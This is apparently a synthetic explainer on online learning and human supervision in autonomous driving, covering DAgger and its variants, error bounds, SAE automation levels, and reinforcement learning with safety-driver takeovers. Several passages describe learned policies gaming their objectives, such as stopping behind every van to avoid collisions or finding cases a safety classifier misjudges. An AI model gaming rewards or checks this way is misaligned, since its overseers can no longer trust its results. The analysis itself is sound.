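# Online learning and human supervision in learning-based autonomous driving

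## How learned driving works and who supervises it

In learning-based autonomous driving, engineers train a model on driving data or let it practise, instead of writing rules by hand for each situation on the road. Training leaves out some situations, and a car in daily use will eventually meet one of them. Online learning is meant to let the system keep improving from what it encounters in use. In the meantime, the usual safeguard is a human supervisor who watches and steps in when the system errs, which may also give the system the example it lacked. Researchers still don't know how safely and efficiently a system can learn this way, or how removing the supervisor will affect safety and public trust.

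### The policy and two ways to train it

The driving policy is the part that learns. It is a function that takes inputs such as camera images, the vehicle's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs a planned path or direct steering and braking commands. In current systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the policy means adjusting these parameters. Many vehicles divide the work among separate modules for perception, planning and control, whereas an "end-to-end" system uses one network for the whole job. Le Mero, Yi and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Imitation Learning Techniques for End-to-End Autonomous Vehicles* that the single network is a black box and harder to verify than modules, which engineers can evaluate one by one.

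Suppose a car on a narrow street has drifted half a metre to the right and is on course to hit a van parked at the right-hand kerb. How the policy responds depends on how it was trained.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what an expert does, usually a human driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, needs only recordings that pair the sensor data from each moment with what the driver did. Training adjusts the policy's parameters until its outputs are as close as possible, on average, to the driver's actions (Yang, Wang et al., 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). The policy does not drive during training. Such recordings are plentiful, and they will include many drivers passing parked vans with a comfortable gap.

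Competent drivers rarely let the car drift far off course, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Engineers have found partial ways round this. Le Mero and colleagues describe DAVE-2, a system from the chip company Nvidia that had three cameras. The views from the left and right cameras resembled those from a car that had strayed from its line, and the engineers paired them with steering that would bring it back. This supplies some of the missing examples, but only for the kind of straying that a shifted camera can mimic.

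Recordings also show what a driver did but not why. Someone who slows and pulls in behind the van may be avoiding an oncoming bus or parking at home, and the camera image can be the same in both cases. One remedy, which Le Mero and colleagues credit to Codevilla and colleagues, is to give the network the driver's intended turn as a further input. A network may also learn the wrong cue. If the recorded drivers usually moved out for the van just as the car in front did, it may learn to follow the car in front. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, lists such causal confusion among the field's main challenges. Closeness to the human path is also a crude measure of good driving. A plain distance measure scores an error of ten centimetres the same in either direction, though here an error to the left is harmless and one to the right may break a wing mirror.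 Yang and colleagues criticise the measure for missing discomfort, since two paths can be equally close to the expert's while one of them involves needless hard braking.

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Engineers commonly calculate the reward from collisions, leaving the road, time left before a possible impact, progress along the route and smoothness. From the drifted position, the policy might hold its course, brake or ease to the left on different attempts. Holding course earns a heavy penalty, braking avoids the van but makes little progress, and easing left scores best, so training adjusts the parameters to make easing left more likely. Drifted positions are no longer missing from training, because the policy's own mistakes repeatedly put the car in them.

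But the policy can learn only from what it tries. If every attempt from that position ends with the car hitting the van, the scores barely differ and, as Yang and colleagues explain, the update teaches the policy little. The policy also learns only what the reward measures. Rewards based on fixed rules tend to miss whether a lane change looks natural or whether the car gave way at the right moment. A policy can also raise a combined score by improving on its easiest component. For example, it could avoid collisions by stopping behind every parked van. Failures on real roads can injure people or damage property, so most failed attempts take place in simulation.

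Developers now tend to combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues describe a first stage of imitation, which gives the policy basic competence, and a later stage called post-training, which refines the policy using rewards, comparisons between better and worse paths, or a stronger "teacher" policy. Le Mero and colleagues found earlier that the complexity and danger of driving held back reinforcement learning and that most of the field's effort went into imitation, but that no longer describes the research accurately.

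### Distribution shift, and the tests that miss it

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters when it drives. It has two sources, which require different remedies.

One reason a learned driving system meets unfamiliar situations is that the world varies more than its training data. For example, a van may have its rear doors open and a ladder sticking out, when nothing in the training data looked like that. As Le Mero and colleagues remark, no finite dataset contains every driving situation, but more varied recordings help.

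The other source is the policy itself. A small steering error moves the car slightly off the line a human would have taken, so the next camera image differs slightly from the training images. The policy's output then becomes a little less reliable, the car moves further off, and the errors compound. Mathematical bounds on how fast they compound have inspired correction methods. More recordings of people driving well do little to help, because they don't include images from a car that has drifted off course. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of training methods, attributes the problem to behaviour cloning treating each moment as an independent sample, when on the road each action changes what comes next.

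The same mismatch can make a weak policy look strong in a test. In an open-loop test, engineers play back a recorded drive and compare the policy's planned path with the one the human took. If the plan veers twenty centimetres towards the van, this counts as a small error, and the error can't grow because the next image still comes from the human's position in the lane. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next image comes from wherever its last action took the car. A drift of twenty centimetres can then grow until the car collides with something.

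Yang and colleagues therefore treat open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators. The label on a test also needs checking. In the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, the policy plans once from recorded images, and the software simulates that plan for a few seconds while the other traffic does not react to it. Yang and colleagues count this as open-loop testing with better metrics. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop because it runs in a simulator where other vehicles react. Driving on real streets is the most faithful closed-loop test, but researchers mostly avoid it because, as *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes, it is unsafe.

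A human supervisor ready to take the wheel makes learned driving less unsafe. In a takeover, which many papers call an "intervention", a supervisor or backup controller replaces the policy's action with its own. If a supervisor grabs the wheel two metres short of a van, the car avoids a crash and its logs record someone steering out of a position that was missing from the original data. Much of the interest in learning from supervision comes from this combination of preventing crashes and collecting training data. Humans can also contribute in other ways. *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical street where pedestrians often cross outside the marked crossings. An operator who knows the street overrides the car and also adds to its reward, so that later training gives more weight to pedestrians.

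### Four things called online learning

Researchers and companies use "online learning" for at least four arrangements, and a claim about one of them often fails for the others.

In each round of correction during training, the policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it encountered, and engineers retrain it on the enlarged dataset. They then repeat the process. DAgger is the best-known method of this kind. Le Mero and colleagues call these methods iterative online training and observe that a single round is behaviour cloning. All the rounds can finish before any customer rides in the car, and the policy may never change afterwards.

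In *on-vehicle learning*, a single vehicle changes its own parameters without a new release from the developer. Two identical cars could drive differently after a few months if one had been driven among delivery vans and the other on a motorway, and neither would drive exactly like the car the developer tested.

*Temporary adaptation or memory.* The system changes how it drives without changing the policy's parameters. It may generate several candidate paths and use a scoring model to choose one, check and revise its first plan, or store a note that a van usually stands at this kerb and use it on the next trip. Yang and colleagues call the first two methods "test-time refinement" and note that the scoring model cannot choose a safe path if every candidate hits the van. These changes are easy to undo because the original policy remains intact.

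*Periodic retraining on fleet data.* Many vehicles send recordings of takeovers and near-misses to the developer, who retrains the policy and sends out a new version. The cars don't learn between versions. Yang and colleagues write that researchers still use takeover data mostly offline, as a fixed dataset for one round of refinement, and that the field lacks a systematic loop for training on failures and then running the new policy on the same hard cases again.

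The confusion goes back to the start of the field. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, learned to steer from a human driver in real time and later drove its test vehicle at up to 55 miles an hour. Le Mero and colleagues describe that training as online. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* classifies it as open-loop because the network only observed while the human drove. Both descriptions are correct. In its most useful broad sense, online learning means updating a policy in repeated rounds from experience gathered while the policy is in use. On-vehicle learning is the strict form. Temporary adaptation does not count because it leaves the policy unchanged. Fleet retraining counts to the extent that the rounds repeat.

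### Who supervises, and who is driving

A supervisor is a person who watches the system drive and can correct it. Several jobs fit that description, and they differ in who is responsible for the driving.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels used in most discussions of self-driving. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the human watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions it was designed for, such as certain streets or weather, and can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 system does the same without those restrictions. Manufacturers assign the level, which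 describes the intended division of work between human and system rather than how well the system drives.

In a Level 2 car, the customer is the driver the whole time, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to a chart of the levels in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). Under SAE's scheme, a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person the system relies on to respond. The scheme assigns duties, and whether people perform them is a separate empirical question.

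A *paid test driver* may sit in the same seat, with the same pedals, and do much the same watching. Yet SAE International classifies a system designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even during road tests, when the test driver has to supervise it and intervene. The system drives and the test driver is responsible for catching its mistakes, so it is awkward to say who is driving. SAE describes its roles as technical and leaves the legal question to others.

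In Britain, it is unsettled who is liable when a robotaxi with a safety driver crashes. Since 3 September 2026, Uber passengers in London have been able to book cars that run on Wayve's software with a licensed safety driver at the wheel. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer must compensate the victim when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and no one has to prove negligence. But the vehicle counts as driving itself only if no individual has to control or monitor it, and the safety driver is there to monitor it. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the safety driver's presence would appear to rule out compensation under this statute, though the answer may depend on the vehicle's operating mode.

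An *on-board safety monitor* is an employee who rides in the car, often away from the driver's seat, and can order a stop but does not steer. None of SAE's five categories of user covers this job. The closest is the passenger who pulls an emergency lever, after which the system carries out the stop. The monitor is therefore responsible for noticing in time that the car should stop, but the system remains responsible for the driving. Driverless operation means that nobody in the vehicle is responsible for watching or correcting the system, so a car with a monitor aboard is not yet in driverless operation.

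News reports often treat two remote roles as one. A *remote operator who drives* steers or brakes in real time over a wireless link and is then as fully the driver as someone seated in the car. A *remote assistant* gives information or advice when the system cannot proceed on its own. In SAE's examples, an assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks, or looks through the cameras and confirms that the object in the lane is an empty bag. The system still does all the driving, including any steering and braking while it waits for advice. If our drifting car were in driverless operation, a remote assistant could not help it avoid the van, because the car would hit the van before anyone asked for advice.

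The boundary between remote driving and remote assistance depends on the definition. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts a person as driving remotely even if they are only watching from beyond line of sight, ready to make an immediate safety-critical intervention. Its 2022 version required the person to perform the driving task in real time. Under the newer definition, someone who watches a screen all day, ready to press a brake button, is a remote driver even if they never press it. A remote assistant, as BSI defines the role, makes no such interventions and so cannot supervise the vehicle's safety from one second to the next.

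### Four views and what divides them

Some researchers think a driving policy should learn from its supervisor's corrections over repeated rounds. Others think it should learn by trial and error, with a human ready to take over before a mistake causes a crash. Proponents of self-evolving systems want the vehicle to evaluate its own driving and improve with little or no human correction. A more conservative view is that developers should retrain centrally and send out fixed releases, whose parameters do not change until a tested successor replaces them.

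Four points are in dispute. The first is whether a human supervisor is reliable enough to be both safeguard and teacher. The second is updates, because a new version that steers around a van correctly may bring a regression, a situation that the old version handled and the new one fails. The third is how safe the car is when nobody inside it can take over. The fourth is what grounds passengers and other road users have for trusting a car with no supervisor, especially if the way it drives keeps changing.

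## Imitation from a supervisor's corrections

Recordings of competent driving rarely show a car drifting towards a parked van. Learning from corrections can supply such examples. The policy drives while a human shows the right action wherever the car ends up, so the training data include the positions that this particular policy reaches. Nobody has to guess in advance which mistakes the policy will make, and the human's effort goes to the situations it handles badly.

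### How errors accumulate over a drive

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two bounds that make this argument precise. Let T be the number of decisions, or steps, in a drive, and let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy picks a different action from the expert. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst, so the total cost of a drive is at most T.

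For behaviour cloning, ε is the error on the expert's own recordings. The policy follows the expert's path until the two first disagree, and the chance that this happens during the drive is at most Tε. After that, the car may be somewhere the training never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, which adds at most T to the cost. Cloning can therefore add at most Tε × T = T²ε to the expert's cost. Ross and Bagnell had published this bound earlier, with an example in which a cloned policy does that badly, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the extra cost.

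In the other bound, ε is the error in the states that the policy itself reaches. The bound also depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof starts with the expert driving the whole route. The policy then drives the first step and the expert the rest, then the policy drives the first two steps, and so on. Each change replaces one expert action with the policy's action, in a state that the policy reached by itself. The two actions differ with an average probability of ε, and when they do, the replacement adds at most u to the cost. After T replacements the policy is driving the whole route, at an extra cost of at most uTε.

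With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound for cloning is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, and the other is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. A drive's cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the cloning bound rules out nothing. The other bound allows the equivalent of one worst-case step per drive.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of corrections. Both figures are upper bounds, and a policy may do much better than either. The two values of ε are also measured in different situations, and an error rate of 1% is harder to reach in the awkward positions a learner gets into than on an expert's path. The advantage also depends on u, which is small on a wide, empty road, where an expert can straighten the car within a few steps, but can be large two metres from the van, where one wrong action may make a crash unavoidable. Ross and colleagues accept that u can be as large as T in the worst case, and the advantage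 over cloning then disappears.

### DAgger, round by round

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed for making the error small in the policy's own states.

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives. Engineers may let the expert's action replace the policy's at randomly chosen steps, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round. This keeps a poor early policy from spending all its time in hopeless positions.
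3. For every state the car visited, the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken there, whoever was in control.
4. Engineers add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies meets the uTε bound to within a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected. The proof assumes a "strongly convex" loss, meaning that the training error is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex, so the bound is not guaranteed for current driving systems and serves only as a guide.

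The driving test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human steered with a joystick, and the policy learned to steer at a fixed speed from the game's images. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free when right beside one.

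### Why a moving car is a bad place for DAgger

When the kart falls off the track, the game puts it back. On a road, step 2 puts a partly trained policy in charge of a real car, and step 3 asks a human to steer without having control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this produces poor labels as well as poor safety. People steer by feedback, turning the wheel a little, watching how the car responds and adjusting. If the policy always has control, turning the wheel does nothing, so the human has no response to watch. If control switches at random between human and policy, the car responds only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. People adapt to the delay or overcorrect, and the policy then learns from the altered behaviour. The paper compares this to the oscillations that pilots can cause when they try to steady an aircraft.

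Keeping β high leaves the human mostly in control, but at β = 1 the procedure is behaviour cloning again, and finding a good intermediate value requires experiments with a real car. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that constant labelling soon exhausts a human driver, which limits the number of rounds.

### Letting the human decide when to take over

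HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) lets the supervisor decide who drives, instead of a coin toss. The policy drives until the supervisor thinks the car has entered an unsafe region. The supervisor then takes the wheel, drives back to safety with uninterrupted control, and returns control to the policy. Only the supervisor's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset. This gives the supervisor normal feedback from the car and lets them keep it safe during training. However, the DAgger bound applies less directly, because it assumes a label for every state the policy visits, and HG-DAgger leaves most of those states unlabelled.

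Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres, which the policy had to weave between. The policy received distances, speed and heading instead of camera images. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as β fell and the policy had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had begun to make the labels less accurate.

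Kelly and colleagues also tested a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while another person, who could see the simulated road, gave corrections through a second wheel and pedals. Over the first 5,000 samples of testing, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They warn that so little data is limited statistical evidence. One collision more or fewer would change the ranking on collisions.

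Kelly and colleagues used takeovers to teach the HG-DAgger policy how to recover, and used their timing to identify where it was unreliable. The policy was an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and they measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs differed. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from positions above the threshold as when it started from positions below it, and left the road about 20 times as often.

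Learning from corrections depends on a supervisor who notices danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out where people can't do that. A later section covers how often real takeovers come late or contain poor driving.

### Letting the system decide

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch constantly. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger instead uses a second network to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives, and only those states go into the new training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer labels than DAgger and completed more laps without a crash. However, the expert was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world. It could take over instantly and never got tired, so the experiment doesn't show how a person would cope with sudden requests to take over.

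A large difference between the robot's steering and the human's may be harmless on an empty road, while a small one beside the van may be dangerous. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls the human when a state is either novel or risky. A state counts as novel when an ensemble of policies proposes different actions for it, which usually means that the training data contain little like it. It counts as risky when a separate network estimates a low chance of finishing the task from there, even if the state is familiar. The human gives back control once the robot's proposed actions are close to the human's and the estimated risk is low.

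Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as C × (L + I), where C is the number of switches to human control, L the time lost in each switch and I the number of steps the human then drives. With five switches, ten steps lost in each and twenty steps of driving after each, the burden is 5 × (10 + 20) = 150 steps. The supervisor sets a budget for switches, say 1% of all steps, and the method sets each of its two alarm thresholds so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next best method, and the people's was 58% higher.

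The robots in that study inserted pegs, and in another test a physical robot routed a cable. A robot arm can hold still while someone turns to help it, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. In driving, the switching time L is therefore a safety problem as well as a demand on the supervisor's time.

### What it means when nobody takes over

If the supervisor lets the car pass the van with a gap of 60 centimetres, the gap was presumably good enough, even if he would have left a metre himself. A method that trains only on his corrections discards this information, but Expert Intervention Learning, a framework from robotics, uses it. It treats the supervisor's corrections as explicit feedback on what to do, and his decision not to intervene as implicit feedback that the robot's behaviour was acceptable. The policy then has to stay within the range that the supervisor tolerates,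 which is easier than copying one preferred path exactly.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how people decide when to intervene, so that both a takeover and its absence provide information about the robot's last action. They report learning usable policies from a handful of interventions, in simulations and on a real robot-arm task. For a car, this could save a lot of labour, because most of a supervised drive passes without a takeover. But a supervisor who is looking at a phone doesn't intervene either, and that inattention would be logged as approval.

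### HiL-OBC: updating while the system drives

The methods so far collect corrections, then stop to retrain. *Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting corrections and training at the same time. Its framework, HiL-OBC (Human-in-the-Loop Online Behavior Cloning), adds a small network to an existing driving policy. From three camera views and the car's motion, the network predicts what a human would do and the probability that a human would need to take over. The system then blends the two policies' actions, using that probability as the weight. In one of the paper's examples, the original policy steered at −0.16 and the human at −0.34, so with a takeover probability of 0.5 the car would steer at −0.25. Blending makes for smooth changes, but if one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the blended action can steer the car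 into it.

The learning cycle begins with a takeover log, in which the system stores, for each correction, the state of the car and its surroundings, the policy's chosen action, the human's action, and whether the human took the controls or gave a high-level command. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, then learns the typical patterns in the human's corrections.

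The update is Bayesian, so the method keeps a probability distribution over possible parameter sets instead of one fixed set. Parameter sets that would have produced actions similar to the human's corrections gain probability, and the others lose it. The system approximates the resulting distribution and takes its mean as the new parameters. In principle, a few odd corrections shift the policy only slightly, because the prior (the distribution before the update) still influences the result. The system starts an update when enough corrections have accumulated or performance has stopped improving, then replaces the running policy without interrupting the drive.

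Human drivers used a keyboard to correct the policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, across eight towns and a range of weather and light. Shi and colleagues applied the method to three existing policies and scored them on the LangAuto benchmark, in which a car follows plain-language instructions. The driving score combines the percentage of the route completed with a violation score, which is 1 if there are no violations. The table gives the results for LMDrive, the strongest of the three original policies.

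| Routes | Driving score, before → after | Route completed (%), before → after | Violation score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0 → 35.6 | 46.9 → 54.8 | 0.724 → 0.650 |
| Short | 50.4 → 64.0 | 61.2 → 73.1 | 0.745 → 0.856 |
| Tiny | 52.1 → 72.6 | 64.7 → 79.9 | 0.787 → 0.920 |

Shi and colleagues report that driving scores rose by 47%, 32% and 32% for the three policies, "with a simultaneous reduction in traffic violations". Those percentages come from the long routes, where the violation score got worse for all three, so the claim is wrong as worded. A car that gets further has more opportunities to break a rule, which may explain part of the decline. The size of LMDrive's gain is also uncertain. Multiplying its average completion by its average violation score gives 34.0 before and 35.6 after, a far smaller improvement than reported. Calculating the driving score for each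 route and then averaging can produce such a gap, but Shi and colleagues don't discuss it.

With human intervention data capped at 1,500 frames, LMDrive scored slightly below its original level on the long and short routes. Shi and colleagues think the network could not learn from so few examples to predict when a takeover was needed. Even with all the data, it correctly predicted both the need for a takeover and the right action in only 61% of cases at its best, and in 53% by the end of training.

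The best evidence for repeated rounds is that the driving score on the long routes fell to 12.7 when Shi and colleagues trained the network once on a fixed dataset. That is less than half of LMDrive's score with no corrections. They attribute the drop to insufficient data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repeated rounds from the effect of more examples. No experiment isolates the effect of the Bayesian update or the live swap. The reported training run took 12 hours on two graphics processors, far slower than learning during a drive would require. The HiL-OBC results therefore support learning from human corrections in simulation, but on-vehicle learning remains an untested proposal. Shi and colleagues list sensor noise and communication delays among the problems that a real deployment would add.

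### Does behaviour cloning need the help?

The T²ε bound has been the standard argument for interaction since 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the T² penalty came from the analysis. They study cloning with log loss, where the policy gives each possible action a probability and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

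Their proof counts whole drives instead of steps. A drive is flawed if the policy and the expert would disagree at any point along it. Until the first disagreement, the car follows the same path whichever of them is driving, so the share of flawed drives is the same in both cases and can be measured from recordings of the expert. A flawed drive has a total cost of at most R, the maximum for any drive. As the number of recorded drives n grows, the share of flawed drives shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the drives are. The older analysis had shown this only for the share of wrong steps, so it included an extra factor of T.

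For a drive of 100 steps with R = 100, u = 1 and 10,000 recorded drives, the older analysis gives a bound of 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1, if we leave out constants and a term for the size of the set of possible policies. With log loss, the bound is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. DAgger's bound is also 0.01, so interaction doesn't improve the bound in this example. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning in every case, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

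The conditions are that the network can represent the expert's policy, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Ordinary driving networks meet the third condition, but human drivers don't meet the second, because they leave different gaps beside the same van. When the expert's actions vary in the same state, the number of drives needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues show that querying the expert doesn't always prevent this growth.

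Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so their experiments met the first condition by design. The imitator did no worse on longer runs when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game. In a toy driving task, where a car on a grid moves left, right or straight ahead to avoid obstacles, its performance fell slightly as the drives got longer. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy being more complex on longer drives.

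The proof fits real steering less well than it fits a grid. Two drivers almost never choose exactly the same steering angle, so if every tiny difference counts as a disagreement, every drive is flawed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the setting of Foster and colleagues ill-suited to continuous control for a similar reason. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a simple policy with continuous actions is trained only on recordings, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, whatever the training method and even in systems that look well behaved.

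The same work also describes remedies that need no supervisor. More complex policies can reduce the problem, as can committing to several actions at a time. Plain cloning avoids it if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. DAVE-2's shifted cameras were an early attempt to get that spread with little effort. But if the controlled system is itself unstable, the exponential growth is unavoidable without interaction. These are worst cases, and the walking figure, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth.

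### What is left for interaction

One remaining advantage of corrections is that they can take less labelling effort. Foster and colleagues count whole drives, but a human who corrects only the bad moments labels far fewer steps. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, redo the comparison with a method in which the expert labels one state per round. They prove that it has the better guarantee if the effort of such a label, relative to one from a recording, is well below R/u. With R = 100 and u = 1, a correction could take ten times as much effort as a recorded action and still be worthwhile. On several simulated walking and running tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The expert there was a trained network, which can label isolated states without difficulty. Human drivers do much better with a stretch of uninterrupted control,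 and Li and Zhang leave the effort of labelling such stretches to future work. They also analyse starting from recordings and adding corrections, which is closer to what driving developers do, and show that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone.

Corrections also help when the policy can't copy the expert perfectly. A human driver may hear a siren or make eye contact with a pedestrian, while the network gets only its sensor readings. Some error is then permanent, and it can again grow with the length of the drive, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Corrections let the policy learn to recover from these errors. Foster and colleagues give an artificial two-step example in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a mistake there is easy to repair. DAgger learns the repair from a few attempts, while cloning needs many recordings to get the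 first move right.

Both advantages shrink when recovery is hard. As the car closes on the van, u rises towards R and the ratio R/u falls towards 1, so a correction is worth collecting only if it takes no more effort than a recording. In theory, corrections are therefore most worthwhile when the car is drifting gently with room to spare, and least worthwhile in the last moments before a crash.

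## Reinforcement learning with a human ready to take over

A policy that only copies its supervisor is unlikely to drive better than the supervisor, but reinforcement learning does not have this limit. If a driver always brakes late behind a parked van, an imitator will learn to brake late, while a policy that learns by trial and error may find that slowing earlier gives a smoother ride. Trial and error can also lead to crashes, such as hitting the van. A human who takes over in time can prevent most of them, and each takeover also marks an action as bad. The hope is to gain the benefits of trial and error on real roads with little of the harm.

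### Two early experiments

Wayve, whose software runs in Uber's London cars, tried reinforcement learning with a safety driver on a real car in 2018. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a network from scratch to keep a car in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road, using images from one camera. Each attempt ended when the safety driver thought the car was going wrong and took the wheel, and the reward was the distance the car had covered by then. The policy learned to follow the lane within a handful of attempts. All the training took place on the car.

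The reward needs no list of driving rules, because the safety driver decides what counts as failure. It also gives the policy no incentive to stand still, since a parked car covers no distance. But it leaves out comfort, so a car that weaves within its lane earns the same reward as one that drives straight.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the supervisor's workload in *Trial without Error*, using Atari games rather than cars. For about four hours, a human watched a program learn to play and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a classifier on the human's decisions and had it block actions for the rest of training. The classifier prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple to recognise. In the game Road Runner, where they were more complex, it only made them rarer, because the program kept finding situations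 that the classifier misjudged. Trial and error tends to find these situations because an action that should have been blocked may still raise the score.

Saunders and colleagues estimated human labour by multiplying the time a person needs per decision by the number of decisions that someone has to watch. That number grows as dangers become rarer. Suppose a self-driving car's classifier needs 1,000 examples of danger, and one decision in 100,000 is dangerous. Someone must then watch 100 million decisions, which takes nearly 2,800 hours at ten per second. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of labour in harder environments.

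### How a takeover becomes a learning signal

In Wayve's experiment, a takeover only ended the attempt, and the policy learned nothing from how the safety driver then steered. Later methods learn from both the rejected action and the action the human took instead. Many of them also drop the hand-written reward. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of reinforcement learning experts in which 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% considered their own reward suboptimal.

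These methods use two networks. The policy network chooses an action, and the value network estimates how good each action is in the current situation. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), which Quanyi Li, Peng and Zhou published in 2022, has no reward function. Whenever the human takes over, training raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the action the policy network chose. The policy network then learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

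Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), published by Peng, Mo and colleagues in 2023, assigns a fixed target value of +1 to the human's action during a takeover and −1 to the action it overrides. Most of the drive has no takeover and therefore no label, so PVP estimates the remaining values by temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of an action from the value of what comes next.

Suppose the car is close to the van. The policy is about to go straight when the human takes over and steers left. All values start at 0, and each update moves a value halfway to its target.

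- Steering left has a target of +1, so its value rises from 0 to 0.5.
- Going straight on has a target of −1, so its value falls from 0 to −0.5.

A moment earlier, the policy had let the car drift right and the human had not reacted, so that action has no label. Its target is the value of the next action multiplied by a discount factor, say 0.9. If the policy would still go straight next, the target is 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45, and the value of drifting falls from 0 to −0.225. Over many updates, one takeover lowers the values of the mistakes that led to it.

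The result depends on which next action the calculation uses. The formula in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses the highest-valued next action. In this example that is steering left, so the target becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the value of drifting rises to 0.225. This is reasonable if the policy can already steer out of trouble. Until it can, the formula makes heading for the van look attractive because a human will rescue the car. In practice, algorithms of this kind usually approximate the best next action with the policy's own choice, which keeps the value negative as long as the policy would go straight on.

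In practice, each update uses a large batch of recorded moments, and changing one value also shifts the values of similar situations. Peng and colleagues sample equal numbers of moments with and without takeovers, so that uneventful driving doesn't outnumber the corrections. They also add a behaviour-cloning term that pulls the policy directly towards the human's actions.

### Learning to lean on the human

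HACO penalizes the policy for needing help, but only at the first step of each takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the human's, where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. It is 0 when the two actions have the same direction and 2 when they are opposite. If the policy accelerates straight ahead while the human steers left at constant speed, the vectors are at right angles and the penalty is 1.

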